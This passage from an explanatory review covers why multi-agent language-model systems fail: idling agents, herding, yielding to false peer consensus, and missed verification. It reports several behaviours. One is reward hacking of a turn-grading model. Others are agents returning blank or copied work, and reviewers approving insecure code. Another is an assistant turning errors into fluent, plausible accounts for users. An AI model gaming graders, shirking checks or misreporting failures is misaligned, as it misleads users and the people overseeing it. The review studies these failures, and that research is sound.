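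### Why the number of turns matters

Zhang and colleagues trace the idling partly to a detail of the training method, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model attempts each problem many times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

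ReMA's version also divides each attempt's effect by its number of turns, *T*, so that long conversations don't count for more than short ones. If *Z* is the change that a turn would otherwise cause in the model, the actual change is

*g* = *Z*/*T*.

Suppose two attempts start the same way and both reach the correct answer, one after two turns and the other after six. Suppose also that, without the division, each turn would cause a change of size 1.

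| Attempt | Change from each turn | Total over the attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two turns | 1/2 | 1 |
| Six turns | 1/6 | 1 |

The two attempts have the same total effect, but each turn of the shorter one counts three times as much. Where they diverge, training therefore reinforces the reply that led to the short conversation three times as strongly as the reply that led to the long one. By the theorem, the shorter of two attempts causes the larger change unless *Z* is larger in the longer attempt by at least the ratio of their lengths, which is three here.

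The researchers observed that, in the first 20 steps of training, conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average than the others. This observation connects the theorem to laziness, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the planner solves an easy problem alone while its partner returns a blank, that blank reply is strongly reinforced.

But the division also applies to failures. If both attempts are wrong, training discourages each turn of the shorter one three times as strongly. (Zhang and colleagues write that the shorter attempt is penalised less, but their formula implies the opposite.) When short and long conversations are equally likely to succeed, these effects cancel on average. With a success rate of 60%, for example, a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6, so the average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, and it remains zero whether divided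 by two or by six.

The division therefore can't create a preference for short conversations by itself. It does make the model learn less from each turn of a long conversation, where the reasoning agent is more likely to have done some work. It also seems to matter in practice, because adding it back to the researchers' finished method lowered scores on all four problem sets they checked.

### Rewarding influence

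Removing the division reduced the idling but didn't end it. Zhang and colleagues' full method, Dr. MAMR, therefore also rewards each step for its influence. It masks the step and measures how much the probability of the next step changes. It then averages that change with the changes measured for steps in other attempts that express nearly the same idea, so that an unusual choice of words doesn't distort the estimate. The method adds the resulting influence score to the step's advantage, with a weight of 0.1.

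More active agents have longer conversations, in which the reasoning agent's own early mistakes can mislead it. Dr. MAMR therefore also trains this agent to discard its previous replies and start again when necessary. Restarting earns a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely.

The researchers removed each part in turn. These are the averages over the four sets of problems they used for this test:

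| Version | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 50.0% |
| Without restarts | 47.2% |
| With the division by turns restored | 45.0% |
| Without the reward for influence | 43.6% |
| Original ReMA | 41.0% |

With the full method, both agents' influence grew during training. The team averaged 58.4% on the seven sets of problems, compared with 55.1% for the model trained alone. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the team averaged 62.5%, compared with 58.1% for the model trained alone.

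However, rewarding influence could discourage careful checking, because a check that finds nothing wrong may change almost nothing that follows. In the software pipeline, a tester that runs a sound program and approves it would have little influence on the next step, even though it supplied the check the group needed. Rewarding influence could also encourage confident mistakes, which can change everything that follows. The reward for correct answers limits this danger, but only where someone can score the final answer reliably. Zhang and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics, with two agents and fairly small models from one family, Qwen2.5.

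The researchers tried to assign credit more directly by having another model grade every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the grader without doing the task well.

### Making it pay to contribute

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, start from the public goods game and change its payoffs. In their method, MAC-SPGG, agents take one turn each, seeing either the previous agent's output or everything so far. The last agent's output is the group's answer. Agent *i* receives the reward

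*R*ᵢ = −*ℓ*ᵢ + (*ρ*/*n*)*C* − *P* (if *C* < *B*) + *γ*(*c*ᵢ/*B*)*C*.

The agent's payoff falls with the resources it uses, *ℓ*ᵢ, and includes an equal share of a return on the final answer's quality, *C*. If that quality is below a pass mark *B*, every agent receives a penalty *P*. The last term is a bonus that grows with the quality of both the agent's own output, *c*ᵢ, and the final answer. The constants *ρ* and *γ* set the size of the shared return and the bonus.

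Liang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this game has a single equilibrium, in which every agent contributes and the task succeeds. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning no agent could do better by changing its behaviour at any point in the sequence.

The result depends largely on its conditions. One requires *ρ*/*n* to exceed the cost of a further improvement in quality, even for an agent already doing its best. In the seven-agent game above, this would mean multiplying contributions by more than 7 instead of by 1.6. A contributed token would then return more than a token to the agent that gave it. A selfish agent would contribute without any bonus or penalty, so the condition alone removes the dilemma that the special reward is meant to solve. A designer can still meet the condition, since training rewards don't have to come out of the group's earnings.

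The theorem also assumes that every agent contributes something, on the grounds that a language model always produces some output when prompted. ReMA's reasoning agent, which gave blank replies, is a counterexample. In the 2025 version of the paper, Liang and colleagues simulated three agents that were free to contribute nothing. The first contributed 0.267 out of a possible 1, and the other two contributed the full amount.

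The proof in that version also treats the group's result as the sum of the agents' contributions, but the actual system scores only the last agent's output. If the last agent ignores the earlier agents' work, that work adds nothing to *C*, however good it is.

In their experiments, Liang and colleagues trained a separate policy that controls how each language model generates its output. The team consisted of three small models, Llama 3.1-8B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and each agent saw only the previous output. The method raised the team's accuracy from 79% to 93% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 72% to 78% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. However, Qwen3-8B alone scored 92% on GSM8K when its prompt included worked examples, so most of the gain on that test recovered accuracy the models had lost by working as an untrained team.

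The order of the agents mattered more than whether they saw one previous output or all of them. Teams that ended with SmolLM2, by far the smallest model, scored between 44% and 56% on MMLU, while all other orders scored at least 69%. Qwen3-8B alone scored 66% without worked examples, so the teams ending with SmolLM2 would probably have scored higher if it had copied a stronger model's answer.

Copying undermines another of the theorem's assumptions, that better output always takes an agent more work to produce. An agent that copies its predecessor's correct answer receives the same quality score as one that works the answer out, but uses fewer tokens. When the previous answer is good, the reward can therefore favour an agent that does no work of its own.

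## Why do agents drop their own judgment after seeing a peer's answer?

Copying a peer before starting work saves tokens, but agents also abandon answers they have already worked out, when copying saves little or nothing. Deference means replacing one's own judgment with a peer's answer after seeing it. It can be reasonable, because a peer's answer is evidence, and an agent that is often wrong should sometimes change its mind. But economists showed in 1992 that a group can settle on a wrong answer even when every member uses this evidence correctly.

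### How careful reasoners can all end up wrong

Suppose agents choose in turn between answers A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and sees earlier agents' choices but not their evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) works out what happens if every agent makes the best use of this information and tosses a coin when the two answers look equally good.

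The first agent follows its own evidence. The second agent chooses the same answer if its own evidence agrees with the first agent's choice. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second agent picks one of the two answers at random.

Now suppose both have chosen A, but the third agent's evidence points to B. The first two would both choose A with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 if A is right, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 if B is right. The third agent's evidence would point to B with probability 0.3 if A is right, and 0.7 if B is right. The probability that A is right is therefore

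(0.595 × 0.3) / (0.595 × 0.3 + 0.195 × 0.7) = 0.57.

The third agent's best choice is A, even though its own evidence points the other way. It would have chosen A whatever its evidence, so the fourth agent learns nothing new from its choice. The fourth agent and every agent after it then face the same decision. This is an information cascade, a sequence in which later agents follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence.

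If the first two agents disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. Each pair of agents therefore starts a correct cascade with probability 0.595, a wrong one with probability 0.195, and none with probability 0.21. Of the cascades that form, 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about a quarter, are wrong. For evidence that is right with probability *p*, the share is

(2 − *p*)(1 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

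The table compares this with a majority vote among 21 agents that each follow their own evidence.

| Evidence is right | One agent alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | The majority of 21 is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% of the time | 40% | 37% | 17% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 3% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | less than 0.001% |

The cascade does little better than one agent because it uses the evidence of only the first few. Making the sequence longer doesn't help. If each of 101 agents has evidence that is right 70% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong less than once in 10,000 tries, but a cascade would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

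Even so, an agent late in the sequence gains by following, since it is right about 75% of the time instead of 70%. The agents after it lose, because they learn nothing from its choice. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, calls this a herd externality. In his example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, and restaurant A starts as the slight favourite. Ninety-nine of them have private information that favours B, but the one whose information favours A chooses first. The second person's information cancels out the first person's choice, so the second person follows the slight initial preference and goes to A. Everyone else then does the same.

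Each diner in this example gets the full benefit of choosing well, so nobody is shirking and fixing the incentives that Holmström described wouldn't help. Banerjee shows that a group may do better if its first few members can't see each other's choices.

A less drastic remedy is for agents to follow their own evidence whenever the two answers look equally good, which doesn't lower their chance of being right. *Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) uses this rule, under which a cascade begins only when one answer leads by two choices. If each agent's evidence is right 70% of the time, the share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer falls from 25% to 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²), or about 16%.

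Showing agents one another's evidence helps more. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a long enough run of contrary evidence would then reverse a wrong start. Cascades are also fragile because they are based on little evidence. In the example with two early choices of A, a single public test result pointing to B, as reliable as one agent's private evidence, would lead the next agent with evidence for B to choose B. In the software pipeline, the tester saw the reviewer's choice but not the evidence behind it, which is the condition under which cascades form.

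### Songs in parallel worlds

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large populations of language-model agents herd. It adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in separate online markets. Some of the markets showed how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

The agents chose among 48 newly generated songs, which they knew only by title and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with favourite kinds of music. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate worlds:

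- one in which 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices
- eight in which 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had, with the titles in random order
- eight in which 720 agents saw the counts and the most recommended titles came first.

Every world started with all counts at zero. The eight worlds of each kind differed only by chance and by what the early agents chose.

Seeing the counts shifted all 13 models' recommendations away from those in the independent world. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average shift was about nine times as large as for people when the titles were in random order, and four times as large when popular titles came first. Models without a reasoning mode shifted 2.4 times as far as reasoning models with random order and 3.2 times as far with popular titles first. With popular titles first, GPT-5 shifted about as far as people did,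 and the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far as people.

The eight worlds also diverged from each other, so a song could succeed in one and fail in another. Hashemi and colleagues compared how well two things predicted a song's popularity: its share of recommendations in the independent world, and its share among the first 30 agents in its own world. The table gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. (The early figures cover only the choices made after the first 30.)

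| | Independent appeal, random order | First 30, random order | Independent appeal, popular first | First 30, popular first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Gemma's later agents reproduced almost exactly whatever ranking the first 30 agents had set. GPT-5's agents stayed close to the choices they made independently, so a high correlation with the first 30 partly reflects preferences they would have had anyway.

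More capable models tended to herd less. Across the 13 models, the correlation between a general capability index and divergence was −0.85 when popular titles came first and −0.55 when the order was random, the latter just short of statistical significance. Reasoning models also tend to score higher on the index, so the experiment can't separate the effect of capability from that of reasoning. The trend suggests that the strongest models of late 2026 would herd less, but the researchers tested none of them.

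Lower susceptibility didn't ensure that groups corrected their mistakes. People's choices were closer to the independent ranking in the second half of the experiment than in the first in 15 of 16 worlds. The models' choices moved closer in some worlds and further away in others, with an average change near zero when popular titles came first. This may be because agents can't tell how many of the recommendations were themselves responses to the counts. A few hundred recommendations may then carry only as much evidence as a few dozen fully independent judgments, a number called the effective team size.

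The comparison with people is loose. Music Lab's participants listened to a different set of songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. People also preferred titles near the top of a list however the list was ordered, while most models didn't. There is also no correct choice of song, and an agent that must choose four of 48 lyrics to read, knowing only their titles, has good reason to look at what others liked. When agents could choose 12 songs, the divergence and the differences between worlds shrank, though the main patterns remained.

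The number of peers an agent can see also affects its decision, even when the same proportion of them agree. In Baumann and Starnini (2026), *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, agents running a small open model decided whether to share political posts. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The agents had instructions to maximise engagement, so sharing a post is weak evidence that they judged it to be true.

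### A false consensus among auditors

The song experiment can't show whether agents gave up something they knew. Shehata and Li came closer by using a task with a definite answer. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each had to follow a chain of three facts through about 500 tokens of log entries to find an identifier. Text from the GAIA, Multi-Challenge and SWE-bench benchmarks served as background.

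The prompt always included a wrong identifier as a preliminary guess. It also named up to five AI auditors who would check the model's answer. When it named two or more, it added that they had already agreed on that guess. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and background text | No auditors | One | Two | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
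| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA and SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

Without auditors, the models adopted the wrong identifier at most 2% of the time, so it had little effect until the prompt attributed it to peers. The sharp falls in accuracy at two auditors are therefore good evidence that an announced consensus can override a model's own answer. The second auditor itself may not have caused the falls, because the prompt also first announces a consensus at two auditors. In most cases accuracy recovered somewhat with more auditors, which suggests that the announcement mattered more than the number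 of auditors.

Claude's accuracy didn't fall with any of the three backgrounds. The Multi-Challenge result is the most informative because accuracy there started at 52%, so it could have fallen or risen substantially.

Shehata and Li interpret the falls as a form of the social loafing seen in people. But the auditors were only names in a prompt, and any view they expressed was wrong, so the experiment measures yielding to a false consensus more directly than it measures saved effort. Their "loafing rate" is the share of answers that adopted the wrong identifier, and none of their six measures counts the tokens a model used. Because the auditors were never right, the experiment also can't show whether a model that yields would gain from following peers in ordinary work.

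The result closest to loafing is GPT-5.4's on Multi-Challenge with one auditor that hadn't endorsed any answer. Accuracy fell from 98% to 25%, but the model adopted the wrong identifier in only 7% of trials and gave neither identifier in about two-thirds. It may have left the work to the auditor, but the same auditor had almost no effect with the other two backgrounds.

The reasoning traces give some support to the claim that models found the right answer and then dropped it. The earlier 68% figure for valid reasoning comes from GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench with two auditors. It is an average score of 3.4 out of 5 for how many of the three facts the reasoning cited, not the share of traces that were complete. Even if the 23% of answers that were correct all scored 5, the rest would average 2.9, so many of them must have cited at least some of the facts. But on GAIA, GPT-5.4 scored only about 1 out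 of 5 when it had no auditors and answered every question correctly, so the score there depended on how much the model wrote down, not how much it had worked out.

The paper's "Sovereignty Decay Law" has less support. It states that a model's independence *S* falls exponentially with social pressure *L*:

*S* = *S*₀ × e^(−*HL*/*γ*),

where *S*₀ is its independence without peers, *H* is the difficulty of the task and *γ* is the model's resilience. The exponential form follows from an assumption that each further unit of pressure removes the same proportion of the independence that remains. Shehata and Li don't fit this curve to their results. They also infer the amount of pressure from the fall in accuracy, so their results can't test whether pressure causes the predicted fall. The law further implies that enough auditors would overwhelm any model with finite resilience, and to accommodate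 Claude they treat its resilience as approaching infinity.

### Do agents weigh their peers as evidence?

Some of the yielding looks like a reasonable use of evidence. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) had 23 open-weight models answer questions alone, then again after seeing scripted answers from peers. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (a difficult science test) and SimpleQA (which asks for short facts). The first four rows of the table show how often a model gave up a correct answer for the wrong one its peers gave. The last row shows how often it replaced a wrong answer when all its peers gave the right one.

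| What the peers did | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One peer was wrong | 11% | 37% | 43% |
| Most were wrong, one was right | 15% | 46% | 55% |
| All four were wrong | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| All four were wrong and sounded certain | 19% | 48% | 58% |
| All were right | 60% | 70% | 94% |

Models yielded more often when more peers agreed and when the models were less able to check the answer themselves. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the correlation between the models' accuracy and their rate of yielding was −0.92. Peers were less persuasive when they sounded certain and slightly more persuasive when they gave a one-line reason. A careful reasoner might respond similarly. When a model answers only 9% of SimpleQA questions correctly on its own, four agreeing peers are probably a better source than its own memory.

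Some of the correct answers that models abandon were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. To exclude many of these guesses, Hussain and Nielbo looked only at correct answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it. Models still gave up 15% of these answers on MMLU and 34% on GPQA when a unanimous group disagreed.

The psychologist Solomon Asch found in 1951 that people went along with a unanimous group's wrong answer about 32% of the time, even though they only had to compare the lengths of lines. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that could reliably solve the tasks went along with the wrong answer only 10.4% of the time. Each model conformed most on the tasks it was likely to find hardest.

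Other results are harder to explain as careful weighing of evidence. When Shehata and Li told GPT-5.4 that Claude and another GPT-5.4 had agreed on the wrong answer, its accuracy on GAIA was 37% if the prompt listed Claude first and 61% if it listed Claude second, even though the order of the names adds no evidence about the answer. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports that agents followed a stated norm 80–88% of the time, with no consistent difference between a casual remark by a few people and an order from executives. Agents weighing evidence about how firmly the norm applied should have distinguished between the two.

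### Trusting too much and listening too little

In a test by Anthropic, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The instructions didn't warn that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could notice when one contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

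In the other test, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts that only individual agents held showed that the other option was better. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. For the group to succeed, an agent had to recognise that its own information was decisive and argue for it, and the others had to believe it instead of sticking with the apparent consensus.

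Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models chose it only 17–36% of the time, though a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Guessing between the two options would have been right half the time, so those groups did worse than chance. The agents had the necessary information between them but didn't share it or didn't act on it.

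An agent that is more suspicious of its peers will do better against a lying scout but will be slower to accept a decisive fact from a lone colleague. Anthropic therefore argues that raising or lowering an agent's trust in its peers would fix one problem and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at both, but it needs to judge which peer to believe and when.

Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions meant to make models resist wrong peers. Every instruction that clearly helped models keep correct answers also made them less willing to accept corrections. The most effective published one, called Reflection, saved 7.9 of every 100 correct answers on MMLU but lost 15.3 of every 100 corrections. It therefore improves accuracy only if a model that disagrees with a unanimous group is right about twice as often as the group is. The researchers' own instruction,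 which told models to change an answer only for a reason they could name, saved 4.9 of every 100 correct answers and lost 10.7 of every 100 corrections.

Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did better on 20 MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. It saved 7.2 of every 100 correct answers and gained 9.6 corrections, though the gain in corrections was barely statistically significant. On subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference. On GPQA, where these models often fail to complete the reasoning correctly, it made them resist both right and wrong peers. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) likewise found that general instructions to reason or reflect didn't reliably reduce harmful changes of mind while preserving useful ones.

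## Why do mistakes pass through the agents meant to catch them?

A reviewing agent can defer to the work it is checking, as agents did in the conformity experiments. But many mistakes get through because the agent runs the wrong test, looks at the wrong part of the work or doesn't check at all. Verification means testing whether an output is correct before using it. Verification failures make up nearly a quarter of the failures in MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy.

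### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri and colleagues built the MAST taxonomy in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) from execution traces, which are complete logs of what each agent wrote and did. The traces came from seven frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Experts read 150 traces and based the categories on what they saw. Annotators then labelled traces independently and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A language model applied the finished taxonomy to more than 1,600 traces. The table gives each failure mode's share of total failures, and a single trace can contain several.

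| Group | Failure modes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), stepping out of role (1.5%) | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) | 32.3% |
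| Task verification | Wrong checking (9.1%), no checking or incomplete checking (8.2%), stopping early (6.2%) | 23.5% |

Stopping early means the agents end the task before they have met its goals or exchanged the information they need. Incomplete checking means an agent checks only part of the result. In one ChatDev run, the agent checking a chess program confirmed that the code compiled but didn't run it or test it against the rules of chess. Wrong checking means an agent checked the result but failed to validate something crucial. This was the most common of the three failures, so adding a checker to a team doesn't ensure that mistakes are caught.

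These percentages come from the paper's latest revision, but older ones still circulate. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 21.3% for verification, which comes from an earlier version with just over 200 traces. Even the latest figures describe fairly old systems, which ran on GPT-4-generation and Claude 3-generation models, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) cites Cemri and colleagues for failure rates of 41–87% "in production", but those rates come from benchmark tasks.

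The shares also depend on how a system is built. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that repeated steps, lost history and restarted conversations, as MAST defines them, don't arise among agents that each keep a private context. Those three modes account for 20.7% of the failures in the table. If they disappeared and nothing else changed, verification's share would rise from 23.5% to about 30%, even though the checking would be no worse.

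The 23.5% figure also doesn't measure the share of failures that better checking would prevent. If a planner misreads a request and no later agent notices, an annotator may record only the misreading, even though comparing the result with the original request would have exposed it.

### Failures that raise no alarm

A failure is silent if the system finishes normally and nothing signals that the result is wrong. An agent that trusts whatever it receives will stop at an error message, but it has no reason to stop at a silent failure.

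*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of organising agents on questions with known answers, using small models from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to GPT-5-mini. About three-quarters of the failures were silent, with incomplete or vague answers making up 48% of all failures and wrong facts 28%. Exceptions and timeouts, which ordinary software can detect without reading the answer, made up only 8%. Most of the rest were empty answers. Ma and colleagues count these as explicit failures, but an empty answer goes unnoticed unless the pipeline checks for it. For example, ReMA's planner received a blank reply and declared the problem finished.

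Conventional software tests don't catch all the mistakes that agents miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks. It still had 22 incidents in eight weeks, and at least 28 times an error signal failed to reach a person in a form they could act on. In the kind of failure Wu considers most dangerous, the language model turned an error into a fluent, plausible account and delivered it to the user. These counts come from one system, so they are weak evidence of how often others fail, but they show that a system can pass thousands of tests and still frequently fail silently.

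In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 security-related programming tasks to seven frameworks, four of which used several agents and three of which used one. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers ran each program through functional checks, then used automatic security scans to flag suspicious programs for a person to review. Of 1,030 valid runs, 170 produced code that passed the functional checks but was insecure.

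The multi-agent frameworks averaged about 29 of these silent failures, while the single-agent ones averaged about 18. Much of the difference came from vulnerabilities that the agents themselves introduced, and without these the averages are 18.5 and 14.7. Multi-agent frameworks had more places to introduce them because they produced extra configuration files, build scripts and test code. The reviewers in these frameworks evidently didn't make their output safer than a lone agent's, although the researchers chose the tasks to find varied failures, not to estimate how common failures are.

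### A missing requirement passes three agents

In one of these runs, a mistake got past a planner, an engineer and a reviewer. The program had to read a file at a path supplied by a user. Such a program should confine users to a safe folder, because a path containing ".." can lead out of that folder to private files.

The planner divided the request into reading the file and formatting the response, but left out restricting the path. The engineer followed the plan and joined the user's text to a base folder without working out where the combined path led. The reviewer checked that the program did everything requested and approved it without examining how it handled paths.

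The engineer had followed the plan and the reviewer had confirmed that the program was complete, so neither was idle. But both relied on the plan to tell them what the program needed. Bai and colleagues suggest that handoffs are more likely to lose requirements about what a program should prevent than requirements about what it should do. Once a security requirement is lost, later agents rarely reconstruct it.

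Of the 115 silent failures in multi-agent frameworks, 87 followed one of three similar patterns, in which the flaw began in planning or design and a reviewer failed to stop it. The 170 cases include only flaws that survived to the end, so they can't show what fraction of flaws the reviewers caught. The prompts also didn't ask for extra attention to security, and a reviewer with that instruction might have done better.

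### What the checker can't see

Some mistakes can't be detected from the finished work alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented reference in a paper's bibliography, which can have a plausible title, authors, journal and year. A checker that reads only the paper sees the same text whether or not the cited work exists, so it can't be right in both cases. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that if two runs leave identical records but only one has gone wrong, no checker that reads only the record can classify both correctly. Adding more checkers that read the same record doesn't help.

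A checker can still be right most of the time, even though the proof rules out one that is always right. It may flag some titles as likely inventions from experience, without looking anything up. To confirm whether a cited work exists, it has to search the literature, which an agent can do as well as a person. Early in 2026, about one in 277 biomedical papers cited a work that doesn't exist, so evidently this search often isn't done.

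A checker can also miss a failure when the record makes a run look more successful than it was. Ma and colleagues describe runs in which the agents kept producing the correct answer in a review loop but never delivered a final result. A judge that could see the system running recorded a failure, but one that read the record afterwards could find the correct answer there and mark the run as a success.

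Like the tester in the software pipeline, outside reviewers of AI research systems often receive a result without the evidence behind it. Ding and colleagues examined 24 of these systems, and only 38% reported any method for verifying that a result was new. Nine could run the whole research cycle without a person, but only one of those nine had an external check inside the cycle, and that system predates agents built on large language models.

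### Checking the form

Other checks miss mistakes because they test something easier than correctness. In another of Bai and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to repair code that built a shell command from a user's input, which lets an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but kept the dangerous call. The new code passed because the tests used only harmless inputs.

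An incomplete defence of this sort can be worse than none if it convinces the next agent that somebody has dealt with the problem. Bai and colleagues used an automatic measure to score how exploitable each flaw appeared. Flaws averaged 17.7 where the agent had attempted an inadequate defence, 10.7 where it had omitted a defence and 8.0 where it had introduced a new flaw. The partial defences may not have increased the danger, since agents tended to attempt them on flaws that are hard to fix completely.

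A conventional program can reject a message that lacks a required field or has the wrong type of data. Agents mostly exchange ordinary language, which has no required fields or data types unless a designer adds them at the handoff. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov trace many verification failures to this lack of structure. Even a message with all the right headings can lack content. In their own pipelines, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, later stages didn't verify that the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

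An agent that reads a section labelled "evidence" may also assume, like the reviewer and the tester in the software pipeline, that another stage does the checking. If an agent is wrong about whether an earlier check took place, it can't judge whether another one is worth the effort.

### Blind spots that maker and checker share

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coder may find the same wrong approach convincing. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, frameworks with very different structures often made the same mistake. On 26 of the tasks, at least three frameworks produced silent failures with the same kind of weakness, and these failures make up 107 of the 170 cases. On four tasks, six of the seven frameworks did so. All the frameworks used one model, but they also had the same tasks and nearly the same prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the shared mistakes came from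 the model's blind spots or from misleading tasks.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates among open-weight models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B, for *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They classified the errors in the 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Among these failed debates, single-model teams had more failures to correct errors than mixed teams, but fewer communication problems. The researchers take this as a sign that copies of one model coordinate easily but leave shared assumptions unchallenged.

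Failed correction appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates. That figure is less striking than it sounds, because a debate that ends in the wrong answer has, almost by definition, failed to correct itself. The comparison with successful debates is more informative:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misused tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
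| Failed correction | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in successful and failed teams, but the successful teams recovered from their mistakes. For this comparison, the model that labelled the errors wasn't shown how each debate ended, so it was less likely to find more faults in the failed debates just because they had failed.

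Letting agents search for documents helped much more than changing the team. It cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. A search can reveal a false belief that all the agents share, but another copy of the same model often can't.

A blind spot can come from shared context as well as from a shared model. A reviewer that has read the coder's reasoning starts with the coder's assumptions, including any that are wrong. This may partly explain why Cognition's reviewer, which starts with none of the coder's context, finds so many bugs in Devin's code.

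### Why more checkers can mean less checking

An additional checker may catch mistakes that the others miss, but this may not help overall if the others then check less carefully. In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game, the volunteer's dilemma, in which each player is less likely to act when the group is larger.

Suppose *n* agents each decide whether to check a piece of work without seeing the others' choices. One check protects them all. An agent that checks loses *K*, and if none of them checks, every agent loses a larger amount, *U*. An agent would check if it were alone, but in a group it does best when another agent checks instead.

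If all the agents follow the same strategy, the only equilibrium is one in which each skips the check with some probability *q*. An agent is willing to choose at random only if checking and skipping are equally good. Checking always costs *K*. Skipping costs *U* if the other *n* − 1 agents all skip too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n* − 1). Therefore

*K* = *U* × *q*^(*n* − 1), so *q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*n* − 1)),

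and the chance that nobody checks is

*q*^*n* = (*K*/*U*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

If a check costs one-tenth of the loss, this gives:

| Agents | Chance that a given agent checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1.0% |
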